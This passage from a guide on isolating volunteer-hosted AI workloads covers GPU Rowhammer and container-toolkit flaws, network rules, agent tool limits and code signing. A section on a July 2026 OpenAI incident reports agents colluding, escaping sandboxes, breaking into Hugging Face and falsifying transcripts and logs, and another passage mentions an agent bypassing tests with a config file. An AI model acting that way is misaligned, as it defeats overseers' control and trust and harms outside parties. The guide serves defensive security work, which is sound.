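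A browser uses the same GPU driver as the rest of the PC, and a flaw in the browser or the driver could let a page escape the browser's sandbox. The page may also try to contact devices on the home network, although some browsers now ask the user first. The project's server can send a different program each time the page loads, so the volunteer can't review one version and keep using it.

### How the GPU weakens a sandbox

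A GPU driver is a large, complicated program that runs with kernel privileges. A workload in a container sends requests directly to this driver. The container also needs extra software to use the GPU, usually the NVIDIA Container Toolkit for NVIDIA cards.

In July 2025, NVIDIA disclosed a flaw in the toolkit, CVE-2025-23266. The toolkit runs small programs called hooks while it prepares a container. According to Tenable's *NVIDIA Container Toolkit < 1.17.8 Multiple Vulnerabilities (July 2025)*, an attacker could use some of these hooks to run code with elevated permissions. Someone who supplied a malicious container could therefore escape from it as it started, before any limits on the workload took effect. Version 1.17.8 fixed the flaw. In *NVIDIA Container Toolkit vulnerability* (2025), a notice to European research computing centres, EGI SVG gave the flaw's severity as 9.0 out of 10 and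 told sites to fix it, protect against it or remove the toolkit within a week.

That update is no longer enough, because versions up to 1.19.0 have another flaw, described in Red Hat's *CVE-2026-24260*. The toolkit checks something and uses it a moment later, and an attacker who changes it in between may be able to run code and gain higher privileges. Version 1.19.1 fixes this flaw. A virtual machine with passthrough avoids both problems on the host, because the host doesn't need the toolkit.

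### Bit flips in GPU memory

A more unusual attack, called *Rowhammer*, exploits the way memory chips store each bit, as a small electric charge in cells arranged in rows. If a program reads certain rows very rapidly, charge can leak from neighboring rows and turn a 1 into a 0 or the reverse. This lets the program change data it has no permission to touch, using reads that the operating system treats as ordinary.

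Researchers have known for over a decade that Rowhammer attacks can flip bits in main memory. *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) was the first to demonstrate such flips in a GPU's own memory. The GPUHammer website reports that a single flipped bit reduced the accuracy of another user's model from 80% to 0.1%. The attack corrupted the computation but did not compromise the host.

By April 2026, other attacks could take over the host. The GPU keeps *page tables*, which record the parts of memory each program may use. An attacker who flips the right bit in a page table can gain access to all of the GPU's memory, and then try to use the GPU to reach the PC's main memory. Most PCs have a circuit called an IOMMU that can limit which parts of main memory a device can access. Two of the attacks, GDDRHammer and GeForge, work only if the IOMMU is off. According to Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer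 Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026), it is off by default in the BIOS settings, which a PC loads before its operating system.

*GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026) took over a host with the IOMMU on, starting from an ordinary program with no special rights. An IOMMU has to let the GPU write to some of the driver's memory, because the two exchange messages there. The driver used the data in that memory without checking it well enough. By corrupting the data, the researchers made the driver write to other parts of the kernel's memory, which gave them full control of the machine.

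All of these attacks failed if the owner switched on *error-correcting code* (ECC). The card then stores extra check bits that let it repair one flipped bit in a small block of data and detect two. Three flips can cause the card to accept the corrupted block or "repair" it incorrectly. Earlier attacks caused too few flips for this to happen, so NVIDIA recommended ECC as the main defence.

In *GPUThor*, Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) read the chosen rows much more intensively and caused up to 500 times as many flips per gigabyte as the best previous attack. On an RTX A6000 with ECC on, they found 94 double flips, 26 of them suitable for an attack, and one suitable triple flip. The double flips gave them control of the host only with the IOMMU off, because the card stops the program about 10 milliseconds after detecting the error. The triple flip went undetected and worked even with the IOMMU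 on.

| Attack | Cards on which researchers caused flips | What the attacker gained | Protection that was off |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer (2025) | RTX A6000 | Damage to another user's model | ECC |
| GDDRHammer (2026) | RTX A6000 | Control of the host | ECC and IOMMU |
| GeForge (2026) | RTX 3060, RTX A6000 | Control of the host | ECC and IOMMU |
| GPUBreach (2026) | RTX A6000 | Control of the host | ECC |
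| GPUThor (2026) | RTX A4000, A4500, A5000, A6000 | Control of the host, shown on the A6000 | None for the triple flip, IOMMU for the double flips |

Most of these are workstation cards, but gaming cards can be vulnerable too. Tom's Hardware's *New GeForge and GDDRHammer attacks can fully infiltrate your system* reports 1,171 bit flips on an RTX 3060, compared with 202 on an RTX A6000. In GPUThor, Lin and colleagues found no flips on an RTX 4090, a 3080 Mobile, an A10, an A30, an L4, an L40 or the newer "Ada" workstation cards. This result is encouraging, but it doesn't show that those cards are safe, because the method might not suit them.

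These attacks require the attacker's own program to run on the GPU. A peer who can only send tensors can't carry them out, but an operator, an impostor or a code contributor could. Volunteer hosting would also give them plenty of time, since a volunteer may leave a workload running for weeks. GPUThor took about four days to find usable flips on an A6000 and under two minutes to exploit them.

A hostile workload can damage the card without leaving its sandbox. When ECC detects a double bit flip, the GPU stops working until someone resets it, and the card permanently replaces the affected row with a spare. Each bank of memory has eight spares. On the researchers' A6000, one bank ran out of spares within 18 hours and the card reported itself as defective.

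### Repairs for bit flips

No driver update fully repairs Rowhammer, because the weakness is in the memory chips. According to a summary by OSG (2026), a network that pools computers for research, NVIDIA currently advises using ECC and the IOMMU together and watching for memory errors and unexpected GPU resets. NVIDIA says that a properly configured IOMMU can block or substantially limit the route to the host. It is safer to assume that the IOMMU only limits the route, since GPUThor's triple flip got past it. Still, turning it on would have stopped 26 of the 27 usable flips on that card, and requires the volunteer to make one change in the BIOS settings.

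ECC is still worth using on cards that support it, though most gaming cards don't. It uses about 6% of the card's memory and can slow AI work by up to 10%, but it also makes an attack easier to notice. The GPUThor attack caused about one uncorrectable error an hour on the A6000, so a volunteer whose GPU keeps stopping should end the workload and check the card's error counts. Low counts don't prove the card is safe, because ECC can miss triple bit flips.

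A virtual machine doesn't prevent bit flips. GPUThor caused them on cloud cards from inside virtual machines. With passthrough, however, the driver that GPUBreach corrupts belongs to the virtual machine, and the IOMMU confines the card to the virtual machine's memory, so the attacker should gain control of the virtual machine but not the host. This still needs testing, because the demonstrations of host takeover used cards connected directly to the host.

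### Confidential computing protects the workload from the host

Confidential computing was designed mainly to protect a workload from the machine's owner, though projects sometimes advertise it as a security feature for everyone. The processor encrypts the workload's memory and keeps the operating system and the owner from reading it. Before sending any secrets, a user can ask for attestation, which is evidence of what software the machine is running. A project can also require attestation before admitting a host.

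Lee, António and Khan (2024), in *Privacy-Preserving Decentralized AI with Confidential Computing*, propose this for Atoma, a network in which people send prompts to strangers' computers. They worry that a dishonest computer owner could read the prompts or copy a private model. The volunteer has the opposite problem of protecting their own photographs from an untrusted program that comes from outside.

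A confidential virtual machine still runs under a hypervisor, so it gives the host the same protection as any other virtual machine. Its encryption doesn't add to that protection, and it prevents the volunteer from inspecting the workload's memory. The volunteer can still see how much data the workload sends, limit its resources and switch it off. A home PC is unlikely to support the technology. The compatible hardware that Lee and his co-authors list is server processors from Intel and AMD, and NVIDIA GPUs from the Hopper generation onwards.

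Entropia had to protect the jobs as well as the host machines, because some companies didn't want employees to read the data in the jobs. It encrypted the files and required that employees have no administrator rights (Calder et al.). That requirement was reasonable on company PCs, but a volunteer should not give up administrator rights on their own computer to join a project.

### Setting up the home PC

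Suppose the volunteer's home PC has one NVIDIA card, graphics built into its processor and 96 GB of memory. The volunteer turns on the IOMMU, creates a virtual machine and passes the card through to it. If passthrough doesn't work, the volunteer can fall back on a container without administrator rights. The other settings are similar in both cases.

The workload gets one virtual disk of a fixed size, say 200 GB, and no shared folders, so it can't even read the volunteer's home directory. The volunteer turns off the shared clipboard, since people often copy passwords. In a container, the program's own files can be read-only, with a single writable folder for weights and temporary data.

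**Network.** The workload needs the internet but does not need to contact other devices in the home, such as a printer, laptop or backup drive. These devices usually have addresses in three private ranges, which begin with 10, with 172.16 to 172.31, or with 192.168. The volunteer blocks the workload from all three, and from 169.254, which devices use when no router assigns them an address. Many homes also use IPv6, a newer address system in which a printer may have a public address that a rule for private ranges would not cover. Unless the project needs IPv6, the simplest solution is to turn it off for the workload.

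The firewall that applies these rules must be outside the sandbox, on the host or the router. Otherwise, a hostile program that takes over the virtual machine could remove the rules. V-BOINC used *bridged* networking, which gives a virtual machine its own address on the home network, as if it were another laptop, so it can reach the backup drive. The more common alternative, in which the virtual machine shares the host's address, also leaves the drive reachable unless the volunteer adds a rule.

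A container that uses the host's network connection, as in Agora's documented launch command, is harder to restrict because a firewall can't easily distinguish its traffic from that of the owner's browser. The volunteer should give the container a separate network, forward only the port that Agora needs, and check that peers can still connect. Blocking the workload's access to the router can also stop it from looking up domain names, because home routers often provide that service. The volunteer can use a public lookup service instead.

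If the project uses a relay, the volunteer can set much stricter rules that allow connections only to the relay's address, much as Entropia did for jobs that needed a database. This also prevents a hostile program from using the home connection to send spam or attack other websites, which the rules for private addresses would allow.

**Resources.** Honest mistakes alone justify capping the resources a workload can use. Entropia's operators saw jobs fill disks because a developer had left diagnostic output on, and one faulty job kept starting new threads until it reached the limit. Agora needs 80 GB of memory, so a cap of 84 GB leaves 12 GB for the owner's programs. The volunteer should also cap the number of processor cores and the network speed. In a container, limiting the number of processes also helps.

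The GPU needs a separate power limit, because ordinary container settings don't restrict its power use. NVIDIA's software lets an administrator set a maximum in watts. Lowering a 450-watt card to 300 watts cuts its maximum daily use from 10.8 to 7.2 kilowatt-hours and reduces its heat output, usually with a proportionally smaller loss of speed. With passthrough, the driver is inside the virtual machine, so a program that gains administrator rights there could raise the limit, though a plug that measures power would show the increased use.

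**Updates.** The volunteer should install security updates for the operating system, hypervisor, GPU driver and container software automatically where possible. EGI SVG's one-week deadline for the toolkit flaw is also a good upper limit for serious flaws on home machines. If no fix is available, the volunteer can stop the workload until there is one. This is easier at home than at a research centre because nobody depends on the volunteer's PC.

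### An acceptance test for the sandbox

Sandbox settings can look right and still have no effect. Before starting the workload, the volunteer should open a command line inside the sandbox, with the same settings the workload will have, and try actions that the sandbox should block.

| Action from inside the sandbox | Expected result | Likely mistake if it succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| List the owner's home directory | The folder doesn't exist | A shared folder or drive |
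| Change a file on the host outside the workload's disk | No such file, or permission denied | A writable shared folder |
| Open the router's settings page | No connection | Private addresses aren't blocked |
| Connect to the backup drive, by address and by name | No connection | Private addresses or IPv6 aren't blocked |
| Connect to a program on the host itself | No connection | The workload uses the host's network |
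| List or stop the owner's programs | They aren't visible | The container shares the host's process list |
| Use the host's camera, microphone or clipboard | No device or data | Convenience features are on |
| Control the container engine or hypervisor | Permission denied | The control channel is available inside |
| Write more data than the disk cap allows | The write fails, and the host still has free space | The disk has no fixed limit |
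| Use more memory than the cap allows | The sandbox stops the program, and the PC stays responsive | The memory cap isn't active |
| Raise the GPU's power limit from the workload's account | Permission denied | The workload has administrator rights |

A connection from the sandbox can fail even when the isolation isn't working, for example because the backup drive is in sleep mode. The volunteer should first make the same connection from the host, where it should work, and then repeat it from the sandbox. The volunteer should also check that the workload can use the GPU, write to its own disk and contact the project.

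The volunteer shouldn't use a test program from the project itself unless they can read it, since a dishonest operator could write one that always reports success. Typing the commands by hand takes perhaps half an hour. The test is worth repeating after any change to the router, the sandbox or the project's launch command, because an update can bring back a shared folder or the host's network connection without warning.

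The test finds wrong settings but can't find an unknown flaw in a kernel, driver or hypervisor. The volunteer should therefore keep a recent copy of important files on a drive that is normally unplugged, because a program that escapes can't reach the drive while it is disconnected.

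## Limiting an AI that runs code or uses tools

A volunteer depends on the sandbox more for some jobs than for others, because some jobs only do calculations for a model while others run the code or tool calls the model writes.

### Computing for a model and acting for it

Avraham and colleagues describe an Agora worker as offering the network only three functions: running its layers forwards, running them backwards to calculate corrections, and averaging weights with other workers in its stage. All three take and return numbers, so even a poisoned model has no direct way to act on the host. The developers of Petals, which spreads a large model over volunteers' computers, promise that hosting a server "does not allow others to run custom code on your computer". That promise can hold for a host that only runs calculations, as long as its software has no flaws like those in llama.cpp's RPC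 server.

A worker in the Open Inference Market produces whole answers and sends them to the requester, so if the requester's software acts on an answer, it does so on the requester's machine. The worker still faces some risk because programs on its own computer handle the outgoing text. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the company requires stronger sandboxes both for workloads that run model-written code and for software that model output could compromise. For example, a log viewer that displays answers as web pages might run a script contained in one of them. Displaying answers as plain text avoids this.

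### Giving a model tools

An *agent* is a model connected to a program, often called a *harness*, that carries out requests the model writes in an agreed format. The harness adds each result to the text the model is working from, and the model continues. *UnifiedPlayers* (2026), a method for training models to reason with tools, uses a harness that runs marked blocks of Python in the model's text. The harness returns each block's printed output, any error messages and a status code showing whether the program succeeded.

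The model still produces only text, and the harness acts on that text with whatever permissions the volunteer has given the harness. Telling the model not to open private files is a weak protection because the model may make a mistake or follow a contrary instruction hidden in a web page it has fetched (*prompt injection*). A harness that cannot open those files is much safer.

| Tool | What a harmful request could do | Safer version for a home PC |
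|---|---|---|
| Calculator | Very little, if it accepts only arithmetic | Refuse anything that isn't a number or an operator |
| Reading files | Copy tax returns into an answer | One folder with only the task's files |
| Writing files | Change a program that the owner later starts | One folder that the harness deletes after the task |
| Fetching web pages | Send data out inside a web address, or contact the router | A short list of sites |
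| Running code | Anything the sandbox allows | A separate sandbox with no network |
| Sending email or buying things | Act in the owner's name | Leave it out, or ask the owner each time |

Two tools can be dangerous together even if each is fairly safe alone. An agent that can only read private files can at worst put their contents in its answer, but if it can also fetch web pages, it can send them to a stranger. Asking the owner to approve each action works for an occasional email, but nobody will read every request from a node that handles a thousand tasks a day.

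### Running code in order to grade it

A host can also run model-written code during *reinforcement learning*, which trains a model by letting it attempt tasks and rewarding the attempts that succeed. The usual way to check an attempt at a programming task is to run the code against a set of tests.

Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues (2025), in *INTELLECT-2*, trained a model of 32 billion weights this way. Contributors' machines generated the answers and ran the code in the programming answers, while the operator, Prime Intellect, updated the model on its own trusted machines. The team protected the contributors' machines with a sandbox and "code sanitization", which usually means rejecting or rewriting dangerous commands before running a program. They judged this sufficient for simple algorithm puzzles and wrote that tasks needing access to files would require stronger isolation. That seems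 right. Even for the puzzles, the sandbox probably provided most of the protection, because a filter on Python code, like a filter on pickles, can easily miss a way of writing a harmful command.

INTELLECT-2's worker software manages Docker, a container engine, on each contributor's machine. The container can trigger actions outside itself, such as uploading files, through a connection to the worker software. A hostile program in the container could use this connection too, so the worker software should accept only a few fixed requests over it and check every file path.

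Code from a peer is more dangerous than code from the project's own model. Most programs the model writes are harmless or faulty, but a peer can send a program designed to attack the host and present it as the model's answer. A node that re-runs a peer's answer to check its score is running a stranger's code, which safe file formats were supposed to prevent. Tests are also programs, so a host should be equally wary of tests from a peer.

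### Grading without running code at home

Some projects avoid the problem. INTELLECT-2 graded its mathematics answers with a program that compares expressions, so those tasks needed no model-written code.

Gensyn's *CodeZero* describes a peer-to-peer network that trains models on programming tasks but never runs their solutions. Some models write problems and tests, others write solutions and share them with peers, and an evaluator scores the solutions. The evaluator, a fixed model with 4 billion weights, judges each solution's structure and formatting and estimates whether the code would pass its tests. Not running the code removes the direct danger to hosts, but because correctness is only estimated, a model in training could learn to write code that scores well without working.

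The operator can also run the code somewhere other than a volunteer's PC. For *NousCoder-14B*, Nous Research ran each program in sandboxes rented from Modal, a cloud provider, and allowed 15 seconds and 4 GB of memory per test. A volunteer project could do the same and use home machines only to generate answers. The operator would have to pay for the rented machines, but the tests need only ordinary processors, and volunteers would still supply the expensive GPUs. For most projects this is better than asking volunteers to run the code.

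### Controls for a host that runs model-written code

If a project does run such code on volunteers' machines, each task should run in its own smaller sandbox, here called a *task environment*, in addition to the general sandbox around the workload. A *broker*, a program outside the task environment, can make approved network requests on its behalf.

| Control | What it stops | Legitimate work it prevents |
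|---|---|---|
| A new environment for each task | A program from one task changing the next, or staying on the machine | Long projects that build on earlier files |
| No passwords or access keys inside | Theft of the keys, and misuse of the owner's accounts | Direct use of private code or paid services |
| A broker for network requests | Contact with home devices and unapproved websites | Open-ended web research, and tests that download software |
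| Limits on time, memory and output | Endless loops and full disks | Slow but correct programs |
| No channel between environments | Agents sharing information or coordinating an attack | Deliberate teamwork and shared downloads |
| Logs outside the environment | An agent erasing the record of what it did | Confidential jobs, if the log records their contents |

Yan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Sandman*, describe how Amazon applies most of these controls in its own reinforcement learning. Their service created 3.1 million sandboxes in two weeks. After an agent finishes a programming task, the service copies its changes into a second, fresh sandbox for grading and runs the tests there. The standard commands for resetting a code folder don't fully clean a used sandbox, because they leave installed packages, background programs and system settings as they were. Amazon can reuse a grading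 sandbox up to eight times after checking these, but the check covers only things that the team had seen graders change. It is better for a volunteer to delete a used environment than to try to clean it.

Deleting a sandbox must not depend on whoever requested the task, so a supervising program outside the sandboxes should delete each one at its deadline, whether or not anyone has collected the result. In one of Amazon's stress tests, 5,904 sandboxes remained after the software that requested them timed out, and only a general clean-up at the end removed them. On a home PC with 96 GB of memory, 20 leftover sandboxes of 4 GB each would take up 80 GB.

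Amazon's sandboxes contain no key for the cluster's control system. A home node should likewise keep its admission credential and the owner's passwords outside the task environment. On a rented machine, the volunteer must also block the cloud provider's *metadata service*, which can give access keys to programs on the machine. It normally uses an address beginning with 169.254, so the firewall rule for that range covers it. If a task needs a private service, the broker can hold the key and add it to approved requests, so the agent can use the service without reading the key.

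The broker should refuse everything that the owner or the project has not listed. NVIDIA says that OpenShell, its sandbox for agents, does this and logs the destination, the program and the reason for each decision. However, when Yan and colleagues ran the known correct solutions to 500 programming tasks, blocking outgoing traffic changed the verdict on 11 of them (2.2%). One cause, according to *Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations* (2026), is that some tests download packages while they run. The paper also notes that agents have used package services to fetch existing code from GitHub, so opening the network can spoil the grading too. The best solution is to put the packages a test needs into its environment in advance, as *LEGO-RL* (2026) and others do, so that the environment doesn't need a network.

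*UnifiedPlayers* limits each piece of code to 10 seconds, 512 MB of memory, and Python's standard library. These limits suit short puzzles. On volunteers' machines, a fixed time limit is unfair because the same correct program might finish in 8 seconds on a new processor and need 12 on an old one. The operator can instead time a reference solution on each host and set the limit as a multiple of that time. The host should also cut off output beyond a fixed size and treat what it keeps as untrusted text.

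Even a well-designed control can be missing in practice. Yan and colleagues checked six sandboxes labelled as having no outgoing network access and found that all six could reach the internet, because only a modified version of the software acted on the label. In another check, an unrelated program on the same cluster could run commands inside sandboxes that blocked outgoing traffic but left incoming connections open. Amazon now requires a separate secret for each sandbox and rejects the label unless it also installs the rules to enforce it. A volunteer should repeat the acceptance test from inside a task environment and try to connect to another task environment as part of it.

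The grading program also needs protection from the agent. An agent at Amazon once added a test-configuration file that bypassed the tests, so the trainer now leaves such files out of what it grades. *Train What You Deploy* (2026) describes putting the grading program into the sandbox only after the agent has exited, then deleting it after grading. This keeps the agent from reading the grading program, but a background program the agent left running could still interfere with it. Grading in a separate environment avoids that problem.

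### The cost of a grading node

Suppose, for illustration, that a volunteer's PC grades 1,000 programming tasks a day and needs half a second to start a fresh environment for each one. Start-up takes 500 seconds, or about eight minutes a day. If every program also used its full 10 seconds, the tests would take another 2 hours and 47 minutes. Using a fresh environment for each task therefore adds little time at this scale.

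Total startup time depends on the number of environments, which can be far higher than the number of tasks. *UnifiedPlayers* collects eight attempts at each task and applies four checks to each attempt and to five altered versions of it, for a total of 8 × 4 × 6 = 192 executions per task. It runs each execution in a separate process, which starts faster than a new environment but isolates less. The table shows how much time the illustrative node would spend on stronger isolation if it started environments one at a time.

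| A new environment for each | Start-up time | Environments a day | Total start-up time a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | 0.5 seconds | 1,000 | 8 minutes |
| Task, at Amazon's speed | 3.7 seconds | 1,000 | 1 hour 2 minutes |
| Attempt | 0.5 seconds | 8,000 | 1 hour 7 minutes |
| Execution | 0.5 seconds | 192,000 | 26 hours 40 minutes |

Yan and colleagues measured the 3.7-second median with rules for both incoming and outgoing traffic. Without those rules, the median was 2.2 seconds. Both figures come from a large shared cluster, so a home PC could be faster or slower. Using one environment for each attempt is a sensible compromise because it keeps one attempt from changing another's score and leaves most of the day for grading.

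In *LEGO-RL*, setting up a sandbox took little time on average but occasionally took much longer. A program's time limit should start only when its sandbox is ready, or the node will mark correct answers as failures when setup is slow.

The puzzles don't need a GPU, so the volunteer shouldn't give the task environment access to one. Model-written code then can't attack the host through the GPU driver or GPU memory, even if the same PC uses its GPU to generate answers. The task environments can run as containers inside a virtual machine, with the log on the host, so that a program has to escape both the container and the virtual machine to change the log. If the project needs a broker, the broker should also run outside the virtual machine.

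### The July 2026 incident at OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI ran internal tests of how well its models could exploit software flaws. The agents worked in sandboxes with no general internet access, and OpenAI intended most of them to work alone. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents communicated without permission, gained internet access and broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and into Hugging Face's servers. They obtained a limited amount of private data from Hugging Face. OpenAI says the events didn't affect its customers' data or its products.

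METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack on Hugging Face. The agents seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the test scored them. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. The investigation covered mostly the week from 7 to 13 July, and there was so much material that METR relied heavily on AI agents, which it calls "often-unreliable", to analyse it.

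The incident is good evidence for separating environments from one another. OpenAI had tested the sandbox, but all the agents could use the same internal service for installing software packages, and they used it to exchange messages and reach the internet. A broker can fail in the same way if it is complicated, has wide internet access and lets one agent leave data that another can read. A home broker should fetch only listed files and offer no way to store anything.

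METR also found that agents had falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, though only on a small scale. The agents made some commands appear to do something other than what they did. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, adds that the agents altered some action logs they could access, but the investigators saw no successful change to the source of the transcripts. Keeping the main record out of the agents' reach therefore seems to have prevented them from altering it, but the record could still contain false information that an agent supplied. A host should log events where they happen, such as each connection at the broker, as well as what the agent's tools report.

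During these tests, OpenAI wasn't running several safeguards that it uses for its public products, including monitors that read a model's written reasoning. OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. That estimate may be somewhat optimistic, because OpenAI improved its monitoring after studying this incident.

Impossible tasks also contributed. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board came from those 198. Volunteer projects can reduce this problem by checking tasks before training. Amazon checks that each task's known solution passes and that an empty answer fails, which takes only 0.06 to 0.14 machine-hours per task. A project can also let agents stop and report a task that seems broken without losing reward.

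OpenAI's case isn't unique, since *When the sandbox isn’t safe* (2026) also describes models at Alibaba and Anthropic that went online without permission.

### From one company's data centre to thousands of homes

Afterwards, OpenAI removed vulnerable shared services, reduced permanent access rights and redesigned its networks so that breaking into one workload or service should not be enough to reach the internet. *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* (Campbell, 2026) reports that in October the company also decided to end internet access for its most advanced models during training. A volunteer can keep the firewall outside the sandbox, so that breaking into the sandbox should not be enough to reach the internet. A grading node can go further and give its task environments no network access.

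OpenAI's monitoring is much harder for a volunteer-run system to copy. It uses about 20% as much computing power as the model activity it covers, and staff are expected to pause that activity if they can't rule out a real problem within 30 minutes of an urgent alert. Volunteers may be asleep or on holiday when an alert arrives. In a system like Agora, each worker receives only intermediate numbers, so it has no written reasoning to check. An operator could monitor the text that passes through its own servers, but it would have to read requesters' prompts and pay for the extra computing. Stopping thousands of privately owned machines is also harder than stopping one company's cluster.

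The operator can't rely on every home having the right settings either. For example, if 1% of 5,000 participating homes had a faulty firewall rule, 50 homes would be exposed. Amazon runs a program inside each grading sandbox to check its network access, memory limit and other settings. On a volunteer's machine, the same program would catch honest mistakes, but the owner could change it to report whatever the operator expects.

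A home PC should isolate model-written code more strongly than Amazon's design does. Amazon's sandboxes are ordinary containers in which that code has administrator rights, and Yan and colleagues say they don't claim protection against a malicious neighbour on the same machine. This may be acceptable on a company server that holds no personal files, but it is too weak for a PC with tax returns on it. Amazon's team notes that giving every sandbox its own small virtual machine would require direct access to the hardware or support for running one virtual machine inside another. A home PC usually provides direct access, so volunteers can meet this requirement more easily.

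Volunteers' machines are in separate homes, which makes it harder for one compromised machine to reach the rest, but the project's own services still connect them. Agents could leave messages in any service that one host can write to and another can read, including a distributed hash table. The operator can make this harder by accepting only short records in a fixed format and deleting them when they expire. In CodeZero, models share their solutions by design, which gives them a permanent channel for messages and could also spread poisoned answers.

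The models in volunteer projects are so far much less capable than the ones in the July incident. CodeZero uses models of 0.5 to 4 billion weights. OpenAI describes the main model in the incident as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of its most powerful models at the time. OpenAI expects many other models, including open ones, to reach similar abilities soon. A volunteer should keep the controls in place even if today's model seems harmless, especially if the project can replace it with a stronger one in an update.

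An agent with internet access can also harm people outside the home, and the attack would appear to come from the volunteer's IP address. A home PC is therefore reasonable for running a model's computations or grading code without a network, but a poor choice for running an agent that can browse freely. Volunteers who want to host such an agent should use a rented machine and keep the broker's list of permitted sites short.

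## Controlling who can issue work and software updates

A sandbox limits what a workload can reach, but someone other than the volunteer chooses the workload. One update can replace a program that multiplies numbers with one that runs an agent, so a volunteer needs to know who can send work to the host and who can change its software.

### Four permissions

Some projects let one key or administrator account control everything a host receives. Separating four permissions is safer: submitting requests, setting the model's standing instructions, publishing weights and publishing executable code. Standing instructions are the text a model receives before every request, for example to tell it which tasks to refuse. Each permission needs its own keys, and the host should accept each key for that permission only.

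| Permission | What a dishonest holder could do | What the host checks |
|---|---|---|
| Submit a request | Waste computing time, or try to mislead an agent | The gateway's signature, an expiry time, the size limits, and a job number the host hasn't seen before |
| Set standing instructions | Change how the model answers everyone | A signature from an instructions key, a version number higher than the current one, and a length limit |
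| Publish weights | Replace the model with a poisoned one | The file's digest in a signed list, a format that can't hold instructions, and the expected tensor sizes |
| Publish code | Run any program the sandbox allows | Signatures from several people, the version number, the expiry date and the digest of every file |

The job number and expiry time stop someone from recording a signed request and sending it again later. Each signed message must also state what kind of item it covers. Otherwise, someone who holds only the weights key could sign a program and pass it off as an approved one.

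The host should classify an item by how the host will use it, not by what the publisher calls it. A Python file that comes with the weights is code if the loading tool runs it, and so is a disk image that arrives as a job's input if the host runs it.

A change to the standing instructions can't do much harm to a PC that only does calculations, but on a host that runs an agent it can influence every command the model writes. Instructions and weights on such a host therefore need almost as much protection as code. Changing the list of tools and permitted websites should require the code permission, so that neither a request nor new instructions can give the model another tool.

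### How BOINC signs a program

BOINC uses signatures to control who can issue code, but it leaves jobs unsigned. BOINC's *Code signing* describes the procedure, in which a private key makes the signatures and anyone with the public key can check them.

1. When an operator creates a project, BOINC's software generates a key pair for it.
2. When a volunteer's client joins the project, the project's server sends it the public key.
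3. When the operator releases a new version of a program, a signing tool calculates a digest of each file and uses the private key to turn the digest into a signature.
4. The server sends the files and their signatures to the clients.
5. Each client uses the public key to recover the digest from the signature, calculates the digest of the file it received, and accepts the file only if the two match.

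The private key starts out on the project's server, where an intruder could copy it. BOINC suggests at least encrypting it with a passphrase and decrypting it only to sign a release. An intruder who is already on the server can still get the passphrase by recording what the operator types.

For stronger protection, the operator installs the signing tool on a separate computer, permanently disconnects that computer from the network and generates the keys there. The operator copies only the public key to the server. For each release, the operator carries the program to the offline computer on a USB drive, signs it and carries the signature back. The operator also keeps a spare copy of the key pair somewhere safe, because the project couldn't sign anything if it lost the private key.

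The offline computer protects the key, but it will sign any file the operator brings, including a program that an intruder has changed on the machine that compiled it. Before signing, the operator should therefore compare the file's digest with that of a copy compiled elsewhere.

### Can an intruder on the server send malware?

According to Anderson, offline signing stops an intruder who controls a project's servers from using them to send malware to volunteers. This is true for a new program sent to a host that has already joined the project, as long as the key is safe and the client checks signatures correctly, but it is not true in several other situations.

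**New volunteers.** A client receives the public key from the same server that the key is supposed to protect it against. An intruder could replace that key with their own, and the clients of volunteers who joined afterwards would accept the intruder's programs. Existing clients would keep the old key and reject those programs. But BOINC's instructions say that users have to leave and rejoin a project if the operator changes keys without the proper steps, so a volunteer who saw signature errors might rejoin and accept the intruder's key. The operator can reduce this danger by publishing the key's digest somewhere the server can't change it, but clients would have to check the key they receive against that digest.

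Someone who steals a project's signing key also needs a way to deliver the program they sign with it, such as control of the project's server. BOINC's signatures have no expiry date, so a key stolen years ago still works if the project hasn't changed it. When a project changes its key, it signs the new public key with the old private keys so that existing clients will accept it. A thief who has the old key and controls the server could introduce a replacement key in the same way, which complicates recovery from a theft.

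An attacker might be able to forge BOINC's signatures without entering the room where the offline computer is. BOINC signs with RSA, which is secure only while nobody can factor a very large number in the public key. BOINC's instructions for changing keys, edited in March 2026, still show a 1,024-bit key, and the signing tool in version 7.14.2 (Debian's *crypt_prog.cpp*) lists 1,024 bits as its maximum.

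That length is no longer safe. *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that an Anthropic researcher used Claude and idle GPUs to factor an 896-bit RSA number in September 2026. *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that in November, AI agents working with cryptographers found cheaper ways to factor 1,024-bit keys and forge their signatures. Every client has the project's public key, and anyone who factored it could calculate the private key. Keys of 2,048 bits remain secure.

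Schneier on Security's *Entries Tagged "RSA"* (2026) describes a different attack that has already forged 1,024-bit signatures, using 1,380 processor core-years over about five months. It works only on signatures without padding (extra data in a fixed pattern). BOINC pads its signatures, so this attack doesn't apply to them directly, but factoring the key would still work.

Signatures don't protect volunteers from a dishonest project, because the project holds the key. BOINC's main defence is the restricted user account. BOINC also has a little-used option, described in its *CertSig*, that lets volunteers refuse any program not signed by an outside certifier. SZTAKI, a Hungarian research institute, developed it to move programs between projects. The option is off by default. The certifier can't revoke a certificate, so if someone stole its key, each volunteer would have to delete the certificate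 by hand.

**A flaw in signed software.** An intruder on the server can't change a signed program but can send it any input, because input files carry no signature. If the code that reads the input has a flaw, a malicious file may be enough to run the intruder's code. The BOINC project tells operators to review every change to their source code and check that the libraries they use are safe. These checks reduce the number of flaws but won't remove them all.

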